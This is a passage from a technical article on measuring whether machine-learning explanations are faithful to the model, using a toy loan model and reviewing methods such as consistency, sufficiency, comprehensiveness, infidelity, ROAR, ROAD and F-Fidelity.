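All five have the same average error, so that figure can't be used to choose between them. The Shapley values are exact for the applicant they explain, but applying them to other applicants would give two wrong decisions. The gradient formula is exact for her and for anyone who differs from her in one feature. But it gives the applicant (0,0,0) a score of −0.3, which the model never produces.

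The tolerance matters as much as the range of inputs. If the developer allows an error of at most 0.1 on every row, only the three-feature fit passes, but it approves the applicant (1,1,0), whom the model rejects. The gradient formula has by far the largest single error, yet it matches every decision. A tolerance on scores guarantees the same decisions only if it is smaller than the distance from each score to the approval line. The applicant (1,1,0) scores 0.4 and the line is at 0.45, so the tolerance for this model would have to be below 0.05.

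### Matching outputs without matching the mechanism

Even perfect agreement on scores doesn't show how the model computes them. A program that looks up the eight loan scores in a stored list would give the same outputs as the formula, so no experiment on inputs and outputs could distinguish them. The difference doesn't matter to the applicant, but it may be what matters most to a developer who wants to know how the model will treat a new kind of input.

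*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a case where the difference had public consequences. US courts use COMPAS, a commercial system, to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be non-linear. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in all the datasets she has worked with, so a linear model could use race to approximate their non-linear effects. It would then reproduce the scores well but misrepresent which features COMPAS used to produce them.

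Rudin claims only that COMPAS might not use race, since the system is proprietary and she could not inspect it either. ProPublica's fit could still be good evidence that the scores differ between racial groups, but it is poor evidence about which inputs the program uses. Rudin suggests calling such fits "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, and that label is accurate for an explanation meant to be faithful to the system's decisions.

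### Consistency and sufficiency

Many explanations, such as rules, highlighted words and similar examples, are not formulas, so they don't imply a score that can be compared with the model's. Dasgupta and colleagues define fidelity so that it also covers these explanations. They compare the model's predictions on inputs that are alike according to the explanation.

**Consistency** concerns inputs that receive the same explanation. If two photographs both get the explanation "contains a zebra", the model should assign both to the same habitat. **Sufficiency** concerns every input to which the explanation applies, including inputs that receive a different one. If "contains a zebra" justifies the answer "savannah" once, then any photograph with a zebra in it should get that answer, even if its own explanation mentions a baobab tree. For an input $x$ with explanation $e(x)$,

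$$m^c(x) = \Pr\big(f(x') = f(x) \mid e(x') = e(x)\big)$$

$$m^s(x) = \Pr\big(f(x') = f(x) \mid e(x) \text{ applies to } x'\big)$$

where $x'$ is a random input from the population in which the explanations will be used. Averaging over $x$ gives a figure for the whole method.

Suppose the lender sends the letter "Approved for income and payment record" only to approved applicants with a high income, and to all of them. The letter's consistency is 100%, because everyone who receives it got the loan. But the stated reasons also apply to (1,1,0), whom the lender refused, so the letter's sufficiency is 50% if all rows are equally likely. The anchor "no missed payments and a favoured postcode" has a sufficiency of 100%. For anchors, sufficiency is the same as precision.

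Consistency is the weaker requirement. It is high whenever someone could work out the prediction from the explanation, so a letter that begins with the word "Approved" is consistent whatever reasons follow. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP has perfect consistency, since its contributions always add up to the output minus a constant, and that LIME does not. The SHAP result is correct, but it is weak evidence that the individual contributions describe the model well. Sufficiency would be more informative, but Dasgupta and colleagues don't apply it to SHAP or LIME, whose explanations often have no stated scope.

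The target also affects the result. On the loan model, two applicants who differ only in income have the same gradient and decision but different scores. The gradient's consistency is therefore 100% when the target is the decision and 50% when it is the exact score.

Both measures depend on the population. Dasgupta and colleagues split census records into two populations with different proportions of high earners and compared four explanation methods. Anchors had the highest consistency in one population (0.934) and SHAP in the other (0.885). The researchers also note that an animal recogniser's explanations may reasonably ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia. A fidelity figure measured on the developer's test data may therefore not hold where a customer uses the model.

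A method can also be faithful without anyone being able to confirm it. To estimate either measure for an unfamiliar method, a tester needs several inputs that share an explanation. Dasgupta and colleagues tried four ways of highlighting words in film reviews. Highlighting the word with the largest weight in the model gave an estimated sufficiency of 0.71, Anchors gave 0.61, and always highlighting the first word gave 0.48. Highlighting the entire review gave 0 because no two reviews were the same, although its true sufficiency is 1. Dasgupta and colleagues also prove that if every explanation is unique, no finite sample can distinguish a method with perfect fidelity from one whose explanations are right half the time. The measures therefore favour explanations short enough to appear for more than one input.

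### Recovering the decision and reporting the reasons

Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, consider a company that deliberately alters its explanations, for example to hide the use of gender in hiring. They measure two things. **Decision fidelity** is how well a classifier can predict the model's decision from the input and the explanation. **Explanation fidelity** is how close the reported contributions $H$ are to those of a trusted reference method, $H^*$:

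$$1 - \frac{\lVert H^* - H \rVert}{\lVert H^* \rVert}$$

An explanation can have high decision fidelity without mentioning everything that mattered. In one example, gender might influence hiring decisions, but one candidate's qualifications and social skills are enough to explain why she was hired.

The loan model shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose the reference explanation consists of Shapley values with the baseline (0,0,0), and the lender deletes the postcode's contribution from every letter. The approved applicant (1,1,1) sees 0.2 for income and 0.3 for payments, while the refused applicant (1,1,0) sees 0.2 and 0.1. The payment record gets 0.3 only when the postcode is favoured, because Shapley values give each of these two features a share of their interaction. Anyone who noticed this pattern could recover every decision from the censored letters. Decision fidelity is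 therefore perfect, but explanation fidelity for (1,1,1) is about 0.51 with ordinary Euclidean distance.

Explanation fidelity is also flawed, because it measures agreement with another explanation. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that this reference, such as LIME or SHAP, can be imperfect. An honest lender that reports the gradients 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 scores about 0.31 against the Shapley reference, lower than the lender that hides the postcode. An explanation that doubles every Shapley value scores 0, although it keeps the features' order and proportions. A low score may therefore reflect either deception or a different baseline or unit.

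Schneider and colleagues also prove that an omission can be detected without a reference if two inputs differ only in the hidden feature and receive different decisions. The applicants (1,1,1) and (1,1,0) are such a pair, so the lender couldn't hide the postcode from someone who had both files. It could hide income, because income never changes a decision by itself. With real data a matching pair may not exist, and checking every possible input would take too long.

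### Average fidelity and subgroups

The three-feature fit gets one decision wrong, at (1,1,0), which is outside the favoured postcode. It therefore matches all four decisions inside the postcode and three of the four outside it. The overall agreement of 87.5% doesn't show that the less favoured group gets the worse explanations.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, looked for such gaps in real data. They used four datasets on whether people earn over $50,000, pass the bar exam, die in intensive care or reoffend. They trained a neural network and a logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum into a probability, on each dataset. They explained both models with LIME, SHAP, a small decision tree and a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. They then compared fidelity between sexes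 or between racial groups, measuring the average difference between groups and how far the group with the lowest fidelity fell below the overall average.

LIME's largest gaps appeared with the neural networks. On the law-school data, agreement for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 percentage points below the average. On the income data, agreement differed by 20.6 points between the sexes, and was 6.9 points below the average for the worse-served sex. Those two figures imply that the worse-served sex made up about two-thirds of the records. Balagopalan and colleagues note that the group with the least faithful explanations is not always a minority. Many gaps were small; on the reoffending data, LIME's gap between racial groups was 0.3 points with the logistic regression and 2.4 with the neural network.

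For the decision trees and additive models, fidelity for the worst-served group was up to 13.5 points below the average. SHAP had no gaps when it used every feature, as its local accuracy property guarantees. When Balagopalan and colleagues restricted the explanations to fewer features, gaps appeared for SHAP and widened for LIME. Shortening an explanation to make it readable can therefore reduce fidelity more for some groups than for others. With neural networks, training LIME's surrogates to focus on the cases they got wrong reduced the gaps on three of the four datasets but didn't eliminate them.

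The choice of measure can hide a gap in fidelity between groups. Balagopalan and colleagues also used AUROC, here the chance that the surrogate scores a case the model labels positive higher than a case the model labels negative. For a decision tree imitating the intensive-care logistic regression, AUROC differed by 8.1 points between the sexes, while simple agreement differed by only 1.2.

Equal agreement doesn't guarantee that an explanation will reveal discrimination either. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that a surrogate preserves the model's difference between two groups' average predictions only if the surrogate's average signed error is the same for both groups. The loan model approves two of four applicants inside the favoured postcode and none outside, a difference of 50 points. The three-feature fit approves two inside and one outside, which halves the apparent disparity. The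 income-and-payments formula approves one of four in each group, so the disparity disappears. Yet that formula matches three of four decisions in each group and would pass a test for equal agreement. It wrongly refuses one applicant inside the postcode and wrongly approves one outside it, so a regulator should compare the direction of the errors as well as their number.

To estimate the effect on decisions, Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law-school admissions officer who sees a prediction and an explanation. As they lowered fidelity for the worse-served sex to as much as 15 points below the average, the officer's accuracy differed more between the sexes. They calculate that among 60,000 applicants a year, over 200 would be wrongly admitted or rejected because of the fidelity gap. That figure is less certain than the audit's results, because no real officers took part and the data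 on how people respond to explanations came from user studies of a different task.

### Whether a partial explanation must be wrong

Rudin thinks post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for high-stakes decisions, whatever they are meant to be faithful to. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes, because an explanation that was completely faithful to the model's computation would equal the model, and nobody would need the model. Any other explanation is inaccurate for some inputs. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are incorrect, and a user who can't tell which ones has no reason to trust any of them.

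The first step of her argument holds only if an explanation must be faithful to the whole computation. The rule "approve when the payment record is clean and the postcode is favoured" matches every decision of the loan model, but it is not the model because it contains no scores. The statement "With a different postcode you would have been refused" is exactly true of the applicant (1,1,1) even though it leaves out nearly everything else, so an explanation can be incomplete without being false. A developer can check the same kind of statement about a deep network by changing one feature and running the model again.

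A short rule that is exact over all inputs is much harder to find. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) cites mathematical results showing that, for most non-trivial models, finding explanations that are both interpretable and fully faithful takes an infeasible amount of computation. Rudin's conclusion may therefore be close to right in practice for explanations of a whole network, even though it doesn't follow from her definition.

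Her point about the 90% is stronger, but it applies only if the user doesn't know where the errors are. The three-feature fit is right seven times out of eight, and a user who knows only that can't rely on it for any particular applicant. Once the user learns that it fails only for high earners with clean records outside the favoured postcode, they can rely on it for everyone else.

Rudin also argues that an explanation can be accurate and still leave out too much. She shows two nearly identical heatmaps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". Each may correctly mark the pixels the network used, but neither shows why those pixels count towards a dog. This incompleteness is a fault because the heatmaps omit what the user wanted to know.

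Several philosophers reply that falsehoods are often useful in science. An **idealisation** is a feature of a scientific model that misrepresents its subject, such as a frictionless surface, and *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* argues that LIME works in much the same way. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, add that people rely on human experts' explanations even though these often don't match how the experts reached their judgements. They cite a study by Senoner and colleagues in which heatmaps made teams of radiologists and a model 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions than the black-box system alone. This is evidence that the heatmaps are useful, but not that they are faithful. They also cite Wang and Yin, who found that explanations helped users predict how a model's output would change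 with its input. That finding bears more directly on fidelity, because such predictions would be difficult if the explanations carried no true information about the model.

The comparison with science works best when the model is a tool for studying something else. Oh's main example is a network that detected type 2 diabetes in images of pancreas tissue. Explanations of the network drew researchers' attention to fat cells near the clusters that produce insulin. The researchers then measured the distances and found that the clusters were significantly closer to fat cells in diabetic patients, after controlling for age, sex and body mass. An unfaithful heatmap would have wasted some of their time, but the measurements would have exposed a bad hypothesis. A refused loan applicant has no such safeguard, because her question is about the model itself and she usually can't run it. Oh restricts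 the defence to open, accessible models used for science, so it doesn't cover a system like COMPAS.

An idealisation also needs known limits. A physicist who ignores friction knows that it is missing and roughly when it matters. Oh requires the same of explanations, calling it "awareness of departure", but concedes that the proposal doesn't yet include measurable criteria for how large a departure is acceptable. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees with the defenders that science doesn't demand strict truth, but found that leading feature-importance and counterfactual methods fail as idealisations and need repair. The defenders and Rudin both distrust an explanation whose errors are unknown, so they disagree less than it seems. Rudin's remedy is to use a model that people can read in the first place.

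Some researchers question whether an explanation should be judged only by how well it matches the model's internal causes. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) argues for also judging it by what its reader can do with it, but warns that explanations designed only for readers may have little connection with what the model did. For the loan model, one sentence would be both accurate and useful to the reader: "The fit adds 0.2 for a favoured postcode for everyone, but the model adds 0.4 with a clean payment record and nothing without one." The lender can write that sentence because the model is short enough to write on one line, whereas the developer of a deep network has to run experiments to find where the network departs from the fit.

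## Measuring fidelity by removing and keeping inputs

A deep network is too complex to compare directly with an explanation, but a developer can test the explanation by running the network on altered inputs. If the features in the explanation mattered, removing them should change the output a lot, and keeping only those features should leave it almost unchanged. Most fidelity measures for feature attributions rely on this reasoning, but they differ in what they replace removed features with, how many features they remove, and what they compare the change with.

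### Comprehensiveness and the sufficiency gap

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two such measures for text classifiers. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives its predicted class $j$ for the text $x$, let $r$ be the words that the explanation selects, and let $x \setminus r$ be the text without them. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

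$$\text{sufficiency gap} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and a small sufficiency gap. DeYoung and colleagues call this gap "sufficiency", although lower values are better. Dasgupta and colleagues use "sufficiency" in a different sense, which concerns other inputs to which the same explanation applies.

The approved loan applicant (1,1,1) scores 0.8 under the formula $0.1 + 0.2a + 0.1b + 0.4bc$, where $a$ is high income, $b$ is no missed payments and $c$ is a favoured postcode. If removing a feature means setting it to 0, the three possible pairs give these results:

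| Selected pair | Score without the pair | Comprehensiveness | Score with only the pair | Sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income and payments | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Payments and postcode | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Income and postcode | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Income and payments, the two reasons in the lender's misleading letter, have a comprehensiveness of 0.7. This is the maximum, since removing all three features lowers the score by no more than that. The postcode adds nothing without a clean payment record, so removing the payment record also removes the postcode's effect, and the letter's comprehensiveness includes the effect of a feature it leaves out. The sufficiency gap reveals the omission, because income and payments alone would not have got her the loan.

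Both measures need a list of selected words, but many methods give every word a score. DeYoung and colleagues selected the top-scoring words, matching the average number that human annotators had marked in that dataset. To avoid depending on one cut-off, they also removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the falls in probability, including a fall of zero for the unaltered text. A plot of the output against the share of words removed is called a **deletion curve**. DeYoung and colleagues credit the idea to a 2016 paper by Samek and colleagues on image heatmaps.

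Suppose that two methods both rank the payment record first on the loan model, but one ranks income second and the other ranks the postcode second. Removing the most important features first gives an average fall of 0.475 with income second and 0.425 with the postcode second. A larger fall is better on this deletion curve, so the ranking with income second scores better. Removing the least important features first gives an average fall of 0.425 with income second and 0.375 with the postcode second. A smaller fall is better in this order, so the ranking with the postcode second scores better. Income and postcode have the same Shapley value, 0.2, so the score of a Shapley ranking depends on how the software breaks the tie. The two removal orders disagree here because of a real interaction between two features, although some researchers treat such a disagreement as a sign that the measure is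 faulty.

DeYoung and colleagues compared LIME, gradients, attention weights (the weights a network uses when it combines information from different words) and random scores on seven datasets. On five of them, attention agreed better than LIME with the words that human annotators had marked, but LIME had higher comprehensiveness on all seven, so by these measures the more plausible explanations were often less faithful. The random scores provide a baseline needed to interpret the results. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.437 and the random scores' was 0.081. On a task about clinical-trial reports, where the classifier itself did badly, LIME got 0.006 and random scores got −0.001. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency could also conflict. On a fact-checking task, gradients beat random scores on comprehensiveness (0.059 against 0.034) but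 did slightly worse on sufficiency, with a larger gap (0.136 against 0.122).

### Infidelity

Comprehensiveness uses an attribution only to decide which features to remove, so doubling every number in the attribution doesn't change the score. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) proposed a measure that depends on the numbers themselves. It is the local infidelity from the previous section, with each altered input made by subtracting a random amount $I$ from the original. The measure averages the squared difference between the fall in output that the explanation predicts and the actual fall, so zero is a perfect score.

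The table compares the actual falls for the applicant (1,1,1) with the falls that her Shapley values and gradients predict.

| Removed | Actual fall | Shapley prediction | Gradient prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Payments | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Postcode | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Income and payments | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Income and postcode | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Payments and postcode | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
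| All three | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

Over the three single removals, infidelity is about 0.027 for the Shapley values and zero for the gradients. Over all seven removals, it is about 0.023 for the Shapley values and about 0.046 for the gradients, so the ranking reverses. Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that plain gradients minimise infidelity when $I$ is a tiny change to one feature, and that Shapley values minimise it when $I$ removes groups of features with the weights that Kernel SHAP uses. An infidelity figure therefore means little unless its author reports which removals were used.

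Yeh and colleagues also designed new explanations by choosing a kind of removal and solving for the attributions with the lowest infidelity. One, built for removing square patches, had an infidelity of 2.27 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, compared with 5.78 for SHAP and 16.03 for integrated gradients. The test used the same square patches, so the new method was bound to do well, as they acknowledge.

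The value that replaces a removed feature matters as much as the choice of features. With the refused applicant (0,1,0) as the baseline, the Shapley values for (1,1,1) are 0.2, 0 and 0.4. If the test sets removed features to the refused applicant's values, the infidelity over single removals is zero. If it sets them to 0, removing the payment record lowers the output by 0.5, but the explanation predicts no change, so the infidelity is about 0.083. The infidelity is higher because the second test uses a different baseline from the one the explanation was computed for.

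### Unfamiliar inputs and retraining

Removal tests have a flaw that doesn't appear in the loan model. The loan formula gives a meaningful score for any combination of 0s and 1s, but a network has learned only from inputs like those in its training data, which don't include photographs with thousands of grey dots. If the network's accuracy falls, the missing pixels may have been important, or the unfamiliar grey dots may have caused the errors.

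In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in test photographs from the ImageNet collection with the average colour. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New copies of the network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was still in the pictures, so the original network's accuracy fell mainly because the format was unfamiliar.

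To fix this, Hooker and colleagues proposed **ROAR** (RemOve And Retrain). The tester computes an explanation for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall in accuracy counts as evidence for a better explanation. Hooker and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels from the images in three photograph collections and trained five networks for each setting. As controls, they included a random ranking and a filter that marks edges in the image, neither of which uses the model.

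Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of gradients that discards negative signals on the way back through the network) all did worse than the random ranking at every removal level on every dataset. They also did no better than the edge filter. SmoothGrad's averaging didn't help. But two related methods, SmoothGrad-Squared (which squares the gradients before averaging them) and VarGrad (which takes their variance), did far better than random.

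ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained network, not the one that the explanation describes, so poor scores do not show that most popular heatmaps are worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also note that if several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. If the original network relied on only one of those features, an explanation that correctly named it would get a poor ROAR score.

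A test by Hooker and colleagues on artificial data shows how far the two questions can differ. They generated examples with 16 features, of which four carried information about the answer, and fitted a linear model. They then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until they began removing the informative features. They take this as a success for ROAR. However, their formula adds a shared source of noise to the features, and a linear model can use the 12 uninformative features to subtract that noise from the other four. The fitted model would then have depended on those 12 features, and the fall in accuracy without retraining would partly reflect that dependence. ROAR measures what information the features contain, so its results describe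 the data as much as the model.

### Information in the shape of the gaps

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* pointed out another problem in 2019. A retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, worked out how this distorts ROAR. They imagine a network that has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explanation marks the object, so ROAR blanks it out. The retrained network can then use the position of the gap to answer correctly, so its accuracy doesn't fall and the good explanation gets a bad score.

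Here, $C$ is the class, $M$ is the mask that records which pixels are missing, and $x'$ is the altered image. The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another.

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'|M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M|x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information from the remaining pixel values, which is what a tester wants to measure. The second is the information from the mask itself. The third cancels the second only if the mask is hard to reconstruct from the altered image. When every removed pixel has the same colour, the mask is easy to reconstruct, so the third term is close to zero and barely offsets the second.

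Rong and colleagues measured the size of the leak by training a network on the masks alone, with no pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

Rong and colleagues' fix is to fill each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little random noise, which makes the gaps hard to find. They checked whether eight explanation methods ranked the same when the most important pixels were removed first as when the least important were. With the usual single fill colour, the rank correlation was −0.01, meaning no agreement (1 is the same order and −1 the exact reverse). With the new filling, it was 0.61. Retraining also became nearly unnecessary, because rankings with and without it had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders. The version without retraining, called ROAD, tested one method in about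 33 seconds, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

Agreement between the two orders is only indirect evidence that the measure is right. As the loan model shows, a true interaction can make the orders disagree, and Rong and colleagues say that perfect agreement may not be desirable.

Smooth heatmaps seem to have an advantage in these tests whether or not they are more faithful. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) describes a ROAR test on CIFAR-10 in which one method scored slightly below two others until its heatmaps were blurred, which brought it level with them. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports the same bias towards blurry heatmaps in ROAR and ROAD. This is probably because neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so deleting scattered pixels loses little information when their neighbours remain. Yeh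 and colleagues chose square patches for this reason. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two winning methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread over the image. Part of the winners' advantage may therefore come from the shape of what they delete.

### F-Fidelity

ROAR trains a separate network on the output of each explanation method, which is slow and causes the leak. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2025) instead fine-tunes the model once, on inputs with random parts missing, and uses that copy to test every method. Because the random masks don't depend on any explanation, the copy can't learn to infer the class from which parts are missing. During the test, *F-Fidelity* removes a random portion of the features that the explanation selects, and never more than the share removed in training.

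They also found a practical way to test a measure when nobody knows the true explanation. They took heatmaps from an established method and made six versions of each, replacing more and more of the heatmap with noise, from none to all of it. If the original heatmap was any good, versions with less noise should be more faithful, so a sound measure should rank the six from least to most noise.

The table gives their rank correlations for tests that remove the important pixels, with the sign adjusted so that 1 means the correct order. GradCAM makes coarse heatmaps from a network's late layers. "Partial removal" removes a random portion of the selected features but skips the fine-tuning.

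| Dataset and starting explanation | Plain removal | ROAR | Partial removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, GradCAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, GradCAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the second row, ROAR ranked the versions in almost the reverse of the correct order, with pure noise near the top. F-Fidelity ranked them best, though still imperfectly. In the other three rows, partial removal alone was enough, so fine-tuning mattered in only one of the four cases.

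In tests that keep the important pixels, by contrast, all four measures ranked the degraded heatmaps correctly on both image datasets, including the measure that simply removes the unimportant pixels without any repair. On two text datasets, plain removal gave the right order whether the important words were removed or kept. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the text models' tolerance of missing words, and they recommend plain removal for such models.

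F-Fidelity still tests a modified copy of the model, though fine-tuning changes the model less than training from scratch. The degraded explanations contain random noise, so testing on them shows only that a measure can detect random noise. It doesn't show whether the measure can detect an explanation that, like the lender's letter, consistently leaves out one feature.

### Negative attributions

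It remained odd that integrated gradients scored worse than chance on ROAR, because they have a clear mathematical justification. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) traces much of the problem to the sign of the attributions. ROAR removes features in order from the highest attribution to the lowest, so a feature with a large negative attribution stays in the input almost to the end. That feature may still be highly informative about the class, and the retrained network can learn to use it.

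Even a part of the object can get a negative attribution. Most classifiers compute a raw score for each class and then convert the scores to probabilities with a function called softmax, so raising one class's score lowers the probabilities of the others. Suppose a photograph of a kite (the bird) has a raw score of 2 for "kite" and 0 for "eagle" when one wing is hidden. The probability of "kite" is then 0.88. Showing the wing adds 1 to the kite score and 2 to the eagle score, and the probability of "kite" falls to 0.73. The wing therefore gets a negative attribution for "kite", even though it raised the kite score. When ROAR deletes the pixels with positive attributions, the wing stays in the picture, and a new network can learn to recognize kites by their wings.

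One fix is to rank pixels by the size of their attribution and ignore the sign. In Cai and colleagues' example, with 90% of the pixels removed, this brought accuracy after retraining for integrated gradients to 6% below the accuracy for random removal, so the method did better than chance. They prefer a second fix, which keeps the highest-ranked pixels, deletes the rest and counts higher accuracy as better. They also replace full retraining with a short fine-tuning of the network's last layer on a tenth of the data, which is about 100 times faster.

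With 90% of the pixels removed on three small image datasets, all three methods that Cai and colleagues tested looked worse than random under ROAR. Under the keeping tests, integrated gradients came first every time. They take this as support for their measure because theory predicts that integrated gradients should win. That is weak evidence, since a measure chosen for producing the expected winner can't independently confirm that result. Integrated gradients later did hardly better than random on Swin, a newer type of image network, and this result is more persuasive because they didn't expect it. They suggest that contributions may cancel out along the straight line from the baseline, as in $f(x_1,x_2) = (x_1 - x_2)^2$. This function stays at zero along the line from (0,0) to (1,1) and both features get zero credit, yet removing either one alone changes the output to 1.

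Some researchers disagree about keeping tests. Hooker and colleagues had tried one and found that it barely distinguished the methods, because accuracy stayed within a narrow range whichever pixels they kept. Cai and colleagues also object to repairs like ROAD's, because most attributions describe a comparison with a specific baseline, and filling in the removed inputs with something else tests a different comparison. The example with the baseline (0,1,0) shows that changing the baseline can matter a great deal.

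### Tests against known answers

The most direct way to test a fidelity measure is to apply it to an explanation known to be correct. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, did this with decision trees, which people can read. They trained the trees on artificial images of circles, squares and crosses to predict a number calculated from the count of each shape. For each of 2,000 test images, they listed the pixels the tree had checked to reach its answer. They then applied four fidelity measures to these explanations, first with the shapes on a black background and then on textured backgrounds.

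| Measure | Value they count as perfect | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region Perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86,300,000 |

The first two measures remove features in different ways and calculate how well the attributions correlate with the resulting changes in output. Region Perturbation is the average fall along a deletion curve. Scores on the three measures with a supposed maximum of 1 ranged from 0.22 to 0.79 for the same explanations of the same tree. Infidelity on the black background ranged from 0 to 481 across images. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that none of the four measures is reliable enough for real use.

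Their conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The list of pixels is correct, but each pixel's number is an impurity value, which measures how useful a split was when the tree was built, not how much this image's prediction changes when the pixel changes. Infidelity compares attributions with those prediction changes, so it need not be zero here. Region Perturbation need not reach 1 for a perfect explanation either. No explanation of the loan applicant (1,1,1) can make her score fall by more than 0.7, because the baseline score is already 0.1.

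The comparison between backgrounds is better evidence. Both experiments used the same kind of trees and the same kind of explanation method, but Faithfulness Correlation fell from 0.79 on a black background to 0.30 on a textured one. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues had expected a fall, because black patches look more out of place on a texture.

Yeh and colleagues ran a smaller test in which the right answer was roughly known. They made pictures with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained one network that relied on the image and another that relied on the caption. They showed 16 people the explanations and asked which half the network had used. People were right 88% of the time with explanations built to minimise infidelity, but only 47% to 53% of the time with gradients, smoothed gradients and integrated gradients, which is about the same as guessing. Each figure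 comes from only 32 answers, and the explanations that did best had been fitted to the removal of one half or the other, the same distinction people had to judge. The test supports matching the removals to the user's question, but provides little evidence about infidelity with other removals.

### Choosing and checking a measure

A tester should begin with the claim that the explanation has to support, because that decides the measure.

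| Claim | Measure |
|---|---|
| These features were enough to produce the output | Sufficiency gap |
| Without these features the output would have been different | Comprehensiveness |
| Each feature contributed this much | Infidelity, over the removals the user cares about |
| This feature mattered more than that one | Deletion curves in both orders |
| These features contain information about the class | Retraining, with keeping as well as removing |

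If the user cares about decisions, the tester should count how often the decision changes instead of averaging changes in score. Removing any pair of the loan applicant's features leads to a refusal, so comprehensiveness can't distinguish the pairs when it is measured by decisions. Keeping only one pair at a time does distinguish them, because only the payment record and postcode preserve the approval. The tester should replace removed features with values from the same baseline that the explanation used, and report those values.

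The next step is to check the model alone by removing random features in increasing amounts and recording its accuracy, as Zheng and colleagues suggest. If accuracy stays high, plain removal is probably good enough. If it collapses, as it did for Hooker and colleagues, the tester needs either partial removal or a copy of the model fine-tuned on inputs with random gaps. A tester who uses a copy should say so when reporting the results.

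Every comparison should include a random ranking. Comparisons on images should also include an edge filter, because a heatmap that scores no better than the filter may reflect the picture more than the network. Tests with randomised models serve a similar purpose. A score worse than random doesn't necessarily mean that an explanation is unfaithful. The loan applicant's payment record and postcode determine every decision the lender makes, yet their comprehensiveness is 0.5, while a random pair of features averages 0.6. They do better than random on sufficiency, where a smaller gap is better, with a gap of 0.2 against an average of 0.37.

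The tester should then add noise to each explanation in steps and confirm that the measure ranks the noisier versions lower. A measure that ranks them higher, as ROAR did with GradCAM on CIFAR-100, can't be trusted to compare different methods on that model. A measure is also suspect if blurring a heatmap improves the heatmap's score, if a classifier can predict the class from the masks alone, or if the ranking of methods changes when the tester ignores the sign of the attributions. If the two removal orders disagree, the tester should try another fill value. The filling probably caused the disagreement if it disappears, but an interaction between features may be the cause if it persists. The tester can look for an interaction by removing the features separately and then together.

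## Testing whether a convincing explanation depends on the model

Removal tests require many runs of the model and several decisions about what to remove. A simpler check is to replace the model's weights with random numbers and compute the explanation again. This erases everything the model learned in training, so an explanation that looks the same afterwards can't depend on any of it.

### Random weights and random labels

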